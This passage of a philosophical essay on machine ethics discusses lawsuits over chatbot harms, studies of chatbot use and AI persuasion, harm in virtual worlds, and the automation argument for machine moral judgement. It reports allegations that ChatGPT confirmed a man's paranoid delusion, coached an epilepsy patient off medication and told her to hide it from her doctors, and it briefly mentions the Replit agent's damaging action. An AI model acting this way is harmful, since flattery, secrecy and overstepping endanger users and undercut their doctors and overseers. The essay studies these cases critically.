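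Several newer suits concern adults. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The suits allege that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that a separate state-court suit by his mother's estate was not reason enough to dismiss the suit on behalf of Soelberg's estate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge as reasoning that whether the chatbot caused her death and whether it caused his are not necessarily the same question. The ruling was procedural and decided neither question. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone.

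The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI for wrongful death in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a plan for her to come off the medicine that controlled her seizures and urged her to keep the plan from her doctors. A medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the allegations as unproven and contested. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since withdrawn.

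If the Wan allegations are true, relying on apparent expertise also removed the usual protection against bad advice, a second opinion. Realtid reports that the New York Times reviewed her messages and counted at least 158 times when she expressed worry. This matters for machine ethics because people in trouble often tell a chatbot so, whereas the orders sent to Knight Capital's router contained no information about who might get hurt. Of the ways a virtual agent can cause harm, conversation is the one where sensitivity to the person affected could most plausibly have made a difference.

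*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes more suits that eight state attorneys general announced in a single day in October 2026, as well as five by private plaintiffs that week. The number of suits reflects how many people believe that chatbots have harmed someone, but it is not in itself evidence that they are right.

### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

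Experiments can test some of what the lawsuits allege, though so far in much milder forms. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

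On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence about the effects of chatbots, because the study had no comparison group that went without one. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The association was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day would not remove that effect.

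The random assignment gives better evidence about the kind of conversation. Participants who used text were a little lonelier and more dependent than those who used either voice, and those who discussed personal topics were a little lonelier but less dependent than those with a free choice of topic. The differences in loneliness were tiny, with coefficients of 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. These comparisons hold daily use constant, which can distort the results because the assignment itself changed daily use. The expressive voice led people to talk for about 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text.

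The average participant was about 40 and used the chatbot for just over five minutes a day, and most had never tried a companion chatbot before. The study therefore provides weak evidence that ordinary use does serious damage, and almost none about teenagers who talk to one character for hours every night.

### Chatbots against professional persuaders

There is stronger evidence that a chatbot's words can change what people think and do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

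Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points more than the control conversations did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3 points after choosing the issues and spending about eight hours on paid preparation. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9.

The advantage seems to come mainly from quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

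In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Giving a few pence to a charity is not a harm, and participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters with low stakes. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. But because participants were assigned at random, the experiments do show that words from a program can cause adults to act differently. The finding about accuracy is more worrying than the size of the effect, because it suggests that people can feel well informed when they make a choice based on false claims.

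It is less clear whether a chatbot becomes more dangerous when it adapts its arguments to the individual. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports one study that found messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and a larger one that found only small effects.

### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can accept all this evidence and still doubt that chatbots harm people by talking to them, because users choose to open the program, keep talking and act on what they read. Many users are adults of sound mind whom nobody has deceived. If one of them asks for arguments about a risky investment, gets accurate ones from both sides, invests and loses his money, the sceptic seems right that the loss is his own doing. It would be patronising to extend the exceptions to him, but they do cover children, people with delusions and people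 given false information, who are the users in most of the lawsuits.

The sceptic can also point out that troubled people seek out chatbots. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, 30,000 of these users would die even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and many would leave distressing conversations behind. A collection of such conversations therefore cannot show that the chatbot made things worse. The chatbot may even have helped other users. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbots reduced loneliness and sometimes helped prevent suicide.

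This is a serious objection to drawing conclusions from a list of tragedies. One response is that some alleged victims had no known difficulties. The lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, say he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him unprompted into bleak philosophical conversations. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) adds that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If true, this would count against the sceptic, but teenagers can hide a great deal from their families and the police.

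A better response is that vulnerable people can still be harmed. In law, a victim's unusually thin skull does not excuse the person who struck him. Similarly, a chatbot harmed an unhappy man if it made him suicidal, but not if he was already suicidal and it made no difference. The sceptic's point therefore makes harm harder to prove, but it also gives designers a reason to take extra care, since they can expect some of their users to be unhappy.

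The objection about frank advice, by contrast, concerns what goes wrong when a program takes harm by speech too seriously. A chatbot that tells a man his business plan will fail may upset him. If distress is harm and the program must avoid harm, it will tell him the plan is good, and he may lose his savings. Doctors, teachers and friends would be less useful if they never said anything unwelcome.

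This is a good objection to counting all distress as harm, which Feinberg's requirement of a stake already rules out. On the comparative account, we must also consider what would have happened if the man had heard nothing. His bad week was a small loss compared with the large benefit of keeping his savings. The lawsuits give little support to the fear that concern about harm leads to flattery, since the allegations are mostly that a chatbot agreed too readily. Critics said the same of the model Wan used, and a franker one would have told her to speak to her doctor.

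A program that responds to every sad message with a telephone number will still annoy people who wanted to talk, and some of them may stop talking to anyone. Whether that happens often enough to outweigh the benefit of giving the number is a factual question that a definition of harm can't settle.

### What would count as proof

An investigator trying to show that a chatbot caused one person's death or illness would want the whole conversation, with the time of every message. She would check whether a dangerous idea first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's, and whether the user then acted on something specific the chatbot wrote. Medical records and messages to friends could show how the user was before he started using the chatbot and what else went wrong in his life. She could also rerun the same model many times from the same point in the conversation. If it gave the harmful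 reply in 90 runs out of 100, the original reply was not a rare accident, but the reruns would not show how the user would have responded to a different reply.

Wan's case may be easier to prove than a suicide, because the last step was physical. A laboratory can measure how much medicine was in a patient's blood, and doctors know what tends to happen when someone with epilepsy stops taking it. It is harder to establish whether she would have stopped anyway. Realtid reports that she was worried about the medicine's effect on her speech before job interviews, which gave her a reason of her own to stop.

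Courts do not always require an answer to that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often decide for several reasons together, and that advice can count as contributing to a decision even if nobody can show the person would have decided differently without it. That seems fair as a rule for compensation, but it is weaker as evidence that a better chatbot would have saved her.

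Researchers can compare groups instead of reconstructing individual lives, but the groups must be very large. Suppose one adult in 1,000 has a psychotic episode each year. The expected number of episodes among 981 people over four weeks is about 0.08, so a study of that size would probably include none even if chatbots doubled the risk. Now suppose a company with ten million users introduces a safeguard for a randomly chosen half of them. It would expect 5,000 episodes a year in the half without the safeguard. If the safeguard prevented one in ten, there would be 500 fewer in the other half, about five times the difference that chance typically produces.

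Such a trial would need access to health records, and it would be wrong to withhold a safeguard that the company had good reason to think would save lives. Researchers could instead study changes that have already happened. Character.AI's restriction on users under 18 and OpenAI's withdrawal of the model that Wan used each ended a particular kind of conversation for many people at about the same time. If the chatbots were seriously harming those users, the users' rates of crisis should have fallen afterwards compared with similar people who had never used the chatbots, unless the users moved to another one.

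## Harm inside virtual worlds

Programs that directly affect only things inside a simulation are the hardest case for the claim that software without a body can do harm. A payment program changes somebody's bank balance, and a chatbot's words reach a reader. But when one computer-controlled character robs another, the immediate result is a change to a few numbers in a computer's memory.

### Programs that play against each other

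Some of the first work in machine ethics concerned programs of this kind. In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) built "moral robots", which were programs that did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of simple games. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

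In a tournament where half the programs always cooperate and half always defect, the cooperators average 1.5 points a game and the defectors average 3, if each program meets both kinds equally often. If the cooperators are replaced with programs that can check how an opponent makes its choices and that cooperate only with their own kind, the new programs average 2 points and the defectors average 1. In his book, Danielson promotes such communication and testing, along with copying successful principles, to support the claim that people make morality and that it is rational.

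When a defector exploits a cooperator, the cooperator ends up 3 points below what it would have had if both had cooperated. In the comparative account's formula, utility stands for well-being, and there is no sign that the program has any. Its points are only a score, and entering them as utility would give a harm of 3 without evidence of lost well-being. A programmer who had bet 100 dollars on the cooperator could lose from its defeat, but only because of the bet.

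Danielson therefore did not need a harm-based argument to justify his project. An encyclopedia entry also called *Artificial Morality* traces the approach to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose abstract game let him avoid modelling human moral decisions in full. The games are useful to ethics because people face similar choices that can hurt them.

### The LambdaMOO case

In March 1993, a user of LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual mansion, attacked several other users' characters. The journalist Julian Dibbell described the attack in *A Rape in Cyberspace* (1993), published in The Village Voice. LambdaMOO was a database on a Xerox computer in California. Users typed what their characters said and did, and everyone with a character in the same room could read it.

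The attacker, who logged in from New York University, called his character Mr. Bungle. He used a "voodoo doll", a small program that attributed actions to other people's characters. With it, he made legba and Starsinger appear to perform degrading and violent sexual acts. Their creators, women in Seattle and Pennsylvania, could only read what their characters were supposedly doing. Other users threw Mr. Bungle out of the room, but the doll also worked at a distance, and he continued until an experienced user trapped his character in a virtual cage.

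The woman who played legba posted an angry statement the next evening. Months later, she told Dibbell that she had been crying as she wrote it and that the strength of her reaction had baffled her. The other woman said she was "pissed". This is thin evidence of how much the attack hurt them, but there is little reason to doubt that it hurt them both.

Users could hide another character's text with a command called @gag. This would have spared the women from reading the scenes, but everyone else in the room would still have seen them, so it would have done little to prevent humiliation.

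The voodoo doll case shows that a change to a database can hurt a person, even when the injuries it describes never physically happened. It does not show that a program can choose to do harm, because the doll was not an agent and only displayed what its user typed. Later virtual worlds had similar tools. According to *Virtual harm and attachment*, users of Second Life could hide "collars" in ordinary objects, which let one avatar (the figure that represents a user) control another without the knowledge of the controlled avatar's user.

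### Only a game

When other users asked Mr. Bungle why he had done it, he called the attack "purely a sequence of events with no consequence on my RL [real life] existence". That may have been true of his own life, but it did not address the women's complaint.

A better version of his defence is that games suspend ordinary moral rules. Boxers hit each other and poker players deceive each other, normally without doing anything wrong. Danaher, in *The Ethics of Virtual Sexual Assault*, partly accepts this but gives several reasons why it does not excuse unwanted sexual acts. Many of these acts occur in places where people go to talk rather than play. Others occur during a game but are not part of it, as when a player groped a woman's avatar in a virtual archery game. Even real games have limits, since a rugby player may not deliberately break an opponent's neck.

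The appeal to games is also mainly about wrongdoing rather than harm. A boxer whose nose is broken in a fight he agreed to has no complaint against his opponent, but he has still been harmed. In other cases, agreeing to play can prevent the harm itself, because someone who expects other players to kill her character may not mind when they do.

Wolfendale (2007), in *My avatar, my self*, argues that attachment to an avatar expresses a person's identity and deserves the same moral weight as other attachments that do so. A sceptic could object that a user who minds what happens to an avatar has simply become too involved with a character. Wolfendale argues that we cannot dismiss this attachment without also dismissing attachments to possessions, other people and communities, which most of us take seriously.

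This argument has to establish that legba's user had a stake in what happened to legba. Feinberg's football fan has no stake in the match, so a loss is disappointing but not harmful to the fan. The fan doesn't play in the match, though, whereas users commonly describe what their avatars do as their own actions. *Virtual Selves* gives the example of a Second Life participant who might say "I went up to the professor after class" when he had been sitting alone at his computer. An avatar can also be how a person's friends know her, which gives her a stake in what others do to it.

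Wolfendale's argument does not imply that every attachment to a character is serious. Somebody who created a character five minutes ago probably loses nothing if another user humiliates it. But a user who feels no attachment can still find a violent scene distressing.

### Whether virtual events are real

The philosopher David Chalmers goes further and defends virtual realism, the view that virtual objects and events really exist. On this view, a virtual sword is a real digital object that depends on a structure of bits in a computer and can cause things to happen. Chalmers describes the LambdaMOO attack as "a real virtual assault that really happened to the victim", and thinks that treating virtual worlds as fictions would limit their ethics to the ethics of games and stories.

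Virtual fictionalists such as Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman agree that the bits exist but deny that the sword does. They think the images and text only prompt users to imagine a sword, much as a toy telephone prompts a child to imagine a call.

Fisher, in *Emotion and Ethics in Virtual Reality*, argues that fictionalists can condemn the attack just as strongly. Even if the assault was imaginary, a man really typed the words and they distressed people. Fisher compares this to finding that somebody has written a horrific short story about you. You would know that the events never happened, but you would still be upset that somebody had written it.

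Realism also doesn't establish how serious a virtual act is. Fisher points out that killing an avatar is far less bad than killing its user, even if the avatar and its death are both real. Similarly, if Chalmers is right, one real digital object really exploited another in Danielson's tournament, but this doesn't give the loser any well-being. We can therefore ask who was harmed without settling the dispute over realism.

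It is more useful to distinguish acts that need a body from acts that do not. Fisher cites Philip Brey and Chalmers for the observation that some virtual acts are real acts of the same kind. Two people who talk through headsets have had a real conversation, and someone who uses an avatar to threaten another person for money has committed real extortion. Theft can be real too. In 2012, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands confirmed that two teenagers were guilty of theft for taking a virtual item from another player in the online game RuneScape. Wildman and McDonnell can accept this ruling by saying that the teenagers took the valuable digital object behind the imaginary one.

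### Harassment through a headset

LambdaMOO's users saw only text, but virtual reality headsets surround users with images and sound. In one kind of experiment, people wear a headset that shows a deep pit while they stand on a platform about an inch off the floor. They know they are safe, but their bodies still show signs of stress. Fisher likens this to leaning on the glass at the top of a skyscraper. Therapists also use virtual scenes to treat post-traumatic stress. If a simulated battle can help a veteran recover, a simulated assault can plausibly harm someone.

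Danaher cites a 2018 survey by Jessica Outlaw of more than 600 virtual reality users, in which 49% of the women and 36% of the men reported at least one incident of sexual harassment. In earlier interviews with 13 women who were comfortable with technology, Outlaw and Beth Duckles found that most saw the fear of harassment or unwanted sexual attention as a major barrier to using virtual reality platforms. Some chose avatars with no obvious gender to avoid harassment.

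The survey is eight years old, and headset users may have changed since. It counts incidents, so it does not show how many of these users suffered more than brief annoyance. A woman who stays away from a platform where her friends meet has lost something even if nobody ever harasses her there. But these are mainly problems between people, and the figures do not show how often computer-controlled characters harass anyone.

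### Wrong without a victim

Players also do things to computer-controlled characters that would be serious crimes if the characters were people. Most people accept games in which the player commits virtual murder, but not games in which he sexually abuses a virtual child. The philosopher Morgan Luck, who described this "gamer's dilemma" in 2009, argues that there is no principled reason to treat the two acts differently, since neither has a real victim, so we must permit both or condemn both.

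Some philosophers try to resolve the dilemma by looking at the player. One suggestion is that virtual child abuse typically has a vicious motive, while virtual murder usually doesn't. Stephanie Patridge argues that enjoying virtual child abuse shows a lack of sensitivity towards real victims. Others, including Rami Ali, think the moral difference disappears when we compare the two acts in the same context.

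If either of the first two answers is right, an act can be wrong even though it has no victim and so neither harms nor wrongs anybody. *Why be Moral in a Virtual World?* similarly gives two reasons for regarding virtual rape as immoral, its psychological impact and the attitudes it expresses in the person who commits it. Only the psychological impact is a harm. The argument in *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* does not depend on whether cruel games make players crueller to real people, which would be a harm.

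In *The Robo-Barbie Dilemma*, Luck, Montefiore and Bartel (2025) consider whether the puzzle can help us decide how to treat "artificial moral patients", which people have made to resemble beings that matter morally but which do not matter morally themselves. Their examples include social robots and ChatGPT as well as characters in games.

Explanations based on a player's motive or insensitivity apply poorly to characters that act by themselves. When a bandit in a game kills a villager, it is not known to enjoy the killing, so there is no enjoyment to condemn. Its designer may have a bad motive for creating it, but that is a reason to criticize the designer. A harm-based argument depends on the effect of the bandit's actions.

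### A bully, a merchant and a bandit

A character's action can harm only a being with interests, meaning one that can become better or worse off. It makes no difference whether the action takes place inside a simulation.

Suppose a guard in an online fantasy game runs on a language model and speaks aloud to players. It mocks a girl's stammer every evening in front of her friends, and after a month she is afraid to speak at school. The guard has harmed her. Fisher suggests that people may react less strongly when they know that a character is automated, although they may still feel that its developers have targeted them. But the girl's friends are real people who hear the mockery, so she may feel humiliated in front of them even if she knows the guard is automated.

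The second character is a merchant. A player has a virtual sword that others would buy for 200 dollars. The merchant offers her a shield of the same value, takes the sword and gives her a worthless imitation. She is 200 dollars worse off, as if a shop had cheated her. If the game had warned players that its merchants were swindlers, she would have less of a complaint, like a poker player who falls for a bluff. She would still have lost the 200 dollars. The company could reduce the harm by giving the sword back, which would only require changing one record in its database.

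A player who loses a virtual sword might lose something that matters to her even if the game prohibits sales and the sword has no price. *Attachment to Digital Virtual Possessions in Videogames* (2012) reports interviews with 35 adult players who were attached to virtual goods they considered irreplaceable but did not legally own. The interviews do not show how common such attachment is. If a player won the sword with a friend who has since died, losing it could easily matter more to her than losing 200 dollars.

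The third character is a bandit that attacks only other programs. When no players are online, it burns down a village and kills the computer-controlled villagers. The game restores everything before anyone logs in. The bandit has harmed nobody, just as AlphaGo harms nobody by capturing stones on a virtual board. If players had spent two years building the village and the game could not restore it, the same attack would have harmed them by destroying something they cared about.

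This verdict assumes that the villagers have no interests of their own. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that an artificial being with no morally relevant differences from humans would deserve similar moral consideration. If the villagers were such beings, the bandit would harm them even if no human ever found out.

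## The argument from automation and its reliance on physical harm

Showing that software without a body can hurt people does not show that it should have moral judgement. The usual argument for giving machines moral judgement starts from automation. Writers on machine ethics seldom set it out in full, but it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines increasingly carry out tasks without a human deciding each step.
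2. In some of these tasks, the machines' choices can harm people.
3. Designers cannot foresee every such choice.
4. A machine whose unforeseen choices can harm people should be able to weigh that harm.
5. So some machines should have moral judgement.

Only premise 4 is about what people ought to build. The conclusion follows if moral judgement includes the ability to weigh harm to others and choose accordingly. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that only a very reductive account would equate morality with preventing harm. They are right that morality also concerns things like rights and fairness, but a machine that can weigh harm is capable of at least part of moral judgement.

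The word "harm" must mean the same thing in premises 2 and 4. If premise 2 is about harm of any kind and premise 4 is only about bodily injury, the conclusion does not follow. For example, a program that causes late fees would make premise 2 true, but premise 4 would not apply to it.

### How the versions differ

Allen and colleagues come closest to stating all five steps. They point to driverless trains at airports and on several city metros, and expect autonomous systems to spread whether we like it or not. Their point about systems with hundreds of engineers supports premise 3, and premise 4 is their claim that a machine must register possible harms to minimise them. But they qualify their conclusion: if there turn out to be clear limits to how well people can build or manage artificial moral agents, they would prefer more human intervention to a false reliance on machines.

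Anderson and Anderson argue more directly, from what machines do now and will soon do to the claim that machines will be able to harm people unless somebody adds an ethical component. They mention unforeseen situations only later, as a reason to give a machine general principles instead of a list of correct responses. A machine could satisfy premise 4 by weighing harm accurately, even if it couldn't explain itself, but Anderson and Anderson also want it to justify its choice by citing the principle it followed.

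In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz argues for a stronger version of premise 2, that any ordinary decision can turn into one where somebody may get hurt, and that robots will certainly hurt people. He also supports premise 3 differently, arguing that new objects and events keep appearing, that people put robots to uses nobody imagined, and that designers have even less control over a robot that learns. He imagines a cat that jumps onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner. When the robot starts moving, the cat leaps off in fright and sprains its ankle.

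Scheutz also explains why a machine would need to weigh harms rather than just avoid a list of forbidden actions. A robot with such a list may refuse to act when doing nothing is also wrong. If its designers add inaction to the list, it may face a situation where every option is forbidden. They could then let it choose whichever option best serves its other goals, but those goals may not reflect how bad each option is for the people affected. He thinks that even a calculation that includes moral values will fail in real dilemmas, so he wants robots to reason about norms and obligations in something like the way people do.

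Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, relies least on premise 3. He focuses mainly on dilemmas where every option harms somebody. A designer can foresee such a dilemma and still not know what the machine should do, so Leben moves almost directly from premise 2 to the need for a moral principle. His principle, Leximin, selects the action whose worst-off person does best, and settles ties by comparing the next worst-off people. If he is right, a machine may need moral judgement even when its designers have foreseen every situation it will face.

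### Where the physical harm comes in

Leben brings physical harm into his version of the argument through his definition of a robot. His book begins by listing fields where machines are taking over human tasks, including retail, finance and education as well as transport and war. He then defines a robot as "any physically embodied machine" that can perform complex tasks without direct human intervention. By "complex" he means tasks that involve weighing several options, such as driving and diagnosing diseases. Deciding whether to grant a loan would also be complex, but a program that does this is not a robot because it has no body. He is most interested in robots that operate dangerous vehicles or equipment, perform medical services, or provide security.

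Leben does not claim that software is harmless, but his theory does not need the restriction. Leximin is a rule for distributing what he calls primary goods, which include opportunity and essential resources as well as life and health. A program can deprive somebody of any of these. One of his own examples, the "judge-bot", could run on an ordinary computer in a court. It would use a large database of reoffending rates to estimate the least punishment needed to prevent future violent crime.

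The other authors introduce physical harm mostly through examples. Allen and colleagues open with a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless the driver diverts it towards one, then ask whether a driverless train should take into account that the person on the other track is a child. Anderson and Anderson describe a vehicle that drove itself across 132 miles of desert and the armed robotic vehicles the US Army was developing.

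Scheutz counts emotional harm as well as physical harm, but every machine in his examples is a physical object. One is a baby doll whose realistic crying makes a toddler cry too. The doll upsets the child through its voice and facial expression, and an animated baby on a screen could do the same. His example therefore supports a wider conclusion than the one he draws.

Allen and colleagues also make claims that are broader than their main examples. They mention a search engine that collects legally private data, and they want artificial moral agents to respect privacy, civil rights and individual liberty. They say these machines may operate in "real or virtual environments". Most readers will probably remember the trolley, though, because it opens the article and the search engine gets one sentence.

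Van Wynsberghe and Robbins take the argument to be about preventing physical harm, and complain that Scheutz doesn't make clear which definition of harm he means. His chapter partly resolves this, since it refers to physical and emotional harm, but it doesn't discuss losses of money or privacy. They add that if misusing personal data counts as harm, the argument will cover every device in the house.

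*Artificial Moral Agents*, a recent survey by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, classifies ten papers from 2017 to 2024 by their focus. It labels two "physical", one "conceptual" and seven "both". "Physical" means that a paper discusses machines with bodies, and "conceptual" means that it discusses theory, so the labels do not show that nine of the ten papers rely on physical harm. A paper about a program that allocates loans would fit neither label, even though the definition of an artificial moral agent that the survey quotes includes software.

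The labels also leave out relevant content. The table lists van Wynsberghe and Robbins's article under "both", with service robots and military applications as its scenarios, but one of the article's main examples is Corti, the program that listens to emergency calls. The table also lists Formosa and Ryan's article under "both", with healthcare and autonomous vehicles as its scenarios, although its definition of an artificial moral agent explicitly covers software advisors and conversation bots. Because of these omissions, and because a single reviewer carried out the survey, the table is not good evidence of how many papers depend on physical harm.

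In the survey's discussion of harm prevention, Reiter and colleagues describe a robot that protects an elderly person from an armed thief, a self-driving car in an unavoidable crash, and a car that decides whether to start for a drunk woman fleeing domestic violence. They mention the algorithms that companies such as Google and Facebook run in a separate discussion of whether artificial moral agents are inevitable. There, they say the algorithms' consequences are serious enough to justify considering such agents.

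### No time to ask anyone

Physical examples also make the argument more persuasive because they are urgent. Allen and colleagues write that driverless systems make "split-second decisions" that could be a matter of life or death. Leben would normally require a machine to ask the worst-off person before trading one of her primary goods for another. He makes an exception for cars about to crash, because there is no time to ask, but thinks there is almost always time in medicine.

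The best-known urgent example that doesn't involve a robot is the American power blackout of 2003. Software agents and control systems at power plants started shutdown procedures that left people almost no time to intervene. Wallach and Allen use the blackout to show why the world needs artificial moral agents, according to a review of their book *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

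The five steps do not explain why a person should not make the decision instead. Premise 1 is only that people increasingly do not. When a train is seconds from a fork in the track, urgency is such an obvious reason that a reader may not notice the gap. The gap is much easier to notice when a program takes two days to review a loan application.

A person may also be unable to make a decision because the machine can't reach them or because there are too many decisions to make. In another of Scheutz's examples, a robot looks after a largely immobile patient who wakes up in severe pain and asks for medicine. The robot must consult a supervisor before giving her any, but the wireless connection is down, and it may not reach anyone however long it tries. Knight Capital's faulty router made nearly 1,500 trades a second, too many for any team of people to approve individually.

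### Replacing the word "harm"

We can test how much the argument depends on physical harm by replacing "harm" in premises 2 and 4 with a more exact term. If we use the same term in both, the argument remains valid because its form is unchanged, but the premises become more or less believable.

A wider term makes premise 2, the factual premise, easier to accept, because that premise requires only that some machines' choices can cause such harm. But premise 4, the moral premise, becomes harder to accept, because it applies to every machine whose unforeseen choices can cause such harm.

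On the first reading, "harm" means bodily injury through contact with the machine. Premise 2 is beyond doubt on this reading, since industrial robots have already injured and killed people. Premise 4 is also plausible, because the injuries can be severe. But contact does not help explain why the machine should weigh these injuries, since an overdose from an infusion pump that a virtual agent controls can be just as dangerous as a fall.

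If "harm" means any bodily injury, premise 2 needs more support, because the injury now depends on a device, an institution or somebody's choice. The ransomware research provides some support, since it suggests that patients die when hospitals lose access to their computers. However, the software in those attacks was not an agent choosing what to do. Premise 3 becomes easier to defend, because designers know less about the later steps of an indirect route. Premise 4 raises a practical difficulty, because a program cannot weigh an injury it has no information about. Developers would have to supply that information as well as a way of using it.

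If "harm" means any harm at all, one late fee is enough to make premise 2 true. Premise 4 then becomes hard to believe, because it would require moral judgement from a program whose worst possible mistake is overcharging somebody by a few cents.

The obvious repair is to limit both premises to serious harm, judged by how much the victim loses and whether anyone can restore it. Losing a home or one's life savings would count, but a bruise would not. Premise 2 then needs evidence again. Robodebt caused serious non-physical harm but selected almost none of its own actions, while the Replit agent selected its action but did only modest damage. The lawsuits over chatbots may provide better examples, but their main allegations remain unproven. It is still reasonable to think that agents can cause serious non-physical harm, since they can send the same commands as simpler programs. But the recorded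 cases are weaker evidence for this than factory accidents are for the danger from robots.

| "Harm" in premises 2 and 4 | Weakest premise | Virtual agents covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury by contact | 4, because it makes contact matter without a reason | None |
| Any bodily injury | 2, because the injury depends on other things or people | Those that control medical devices, manage patients' records or give health advice |
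| Any harm | 4, because it includes trivial losses | Almost all that affect people |
| Any serious harm | 2, because few recorded cases combine serious harm with selection by an agent | Those that could cost somebody her life, health, home, savings or liberty |

### A program that refuses treatment

Allen and colleagues imagine an automated medical system that denies a patient a life-saving operation. Though hypothetical, the case is a good test of the argument because the patient may die even though the system never touches her.

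Suppose a health insurer uses a program that reads doctors' requests and approves or refuses payment. A doctor requests a heart operation for a patient who cannot afford it herself. Her chance of surviving the year is 90 per cent with the operation and 40 per cent without it. The program misreads the request and refuses payment. If it makes the same mistake with 100 such patients and nobody corrects it, about 60 will die within the year instead of about 10.

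Somebody could object that the program has not harmed her, because the disease threatens her life and the program has merely failed to help. This is the problem of Robin's golf clubs again, and the answer depends on what she was entitled to expect. If she has paid for a policy that covers the operation, the proper comparison is with her having the operation, so the refusal harms her. If the program were distributing a charity's spare money, it might only have failed to benefit her. A care robot that drops a patient does not raise this question, because the patient was clearly entitled not to be dropped. Premise 2 is therefore somewhat easier to establish for the robot, even when the patient's death is equally likely.

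Whether premise 3 holds depends on how the program works. If it only checks the name of the operation against a list, its designers have already decided the outcome of every request. If it reads the letter and assesses whether surgery is necessary, the designers cannot know in advance what it will do with each request.

The argument covers this program if "harm" means any bodily injury, but not if it means only injury by contact, even though the program's mistake could kill more people than most robots ever will.

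Suppose another patient receives the same mistaken refusal, sells her house to pay for the operation and survives. Her loss is financial, apart from any distress. The version about bodily injury still covers the program, because its mistakes can injure people, but gives no reason for it to consider the loss of her house. Suppose the insurer also has a program that decides whether to reimburse patients after their operations. That program might use the same software and financially ruin just as many families, but the version about bodily injury would not cover it. The version about serious harm covers both programs and both patients' losses.

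Weighing harm could change what the first program does. Suppose it estimates a 30 per cent probability that an operation is necessary. If it is designed only to be right as often as possible, it refuses the request, because refusal has a 70 per cent chance of being correct. But a wrong refusal could lead to the patient's death, while a wrong approval wastes the insurer's money and may expose her to needless surgery, which she and her surgeon can still decide against. A program that compared these losses might approve the request or pass it to a doctor.

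The program may also face a dilemma. Suppose a hospital uses it to allocate the week's last operating slot, and two patients need the slot. A rule never to refuse a life-saving operation cannot help, because the program has to refuse one patient. The first patient has a 60 per cent chance of survival with the operation and 20 per cent without. The second has a 95 per cent chance with it and 50 per cent without.

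If the first patient gets the slot, the two patients' chances of survival are 60 and 50 per cent. If the second gets it, they are 20 and 95 per cent. Leximin gives the slot to the first patient, because the lower of the two chances is then 50 per cent instead of 20. A program that maximised the expected number of survivors would choose the second, because that number is then 1.15 (0.2 + 0.95) instead of 1.1 (0.6 + 0.5). People can reasonably disagree about which choice is right. Both calculations use only the patients' chances of survival. A rescue robot that could reach only one of two people would have to make the same kind of choice.

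### Asking a person instead

The best defence of the narrow version appeals to urgency, not to any special moral status of physical contact. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticises Wallach and Allen's term "(ro)bots" for grouping power grids with programs that search the web for personal data. Power grids may have to react before anyone can intervene, but the data-mining programs do not, and the reviewer sees no excuse for companies that avoid human oversight of them, even if it is expensive. A defender of the narrow version can therefore argue that robots need moral judgement because they sometimes have to act alone, while most software can wait for a person.

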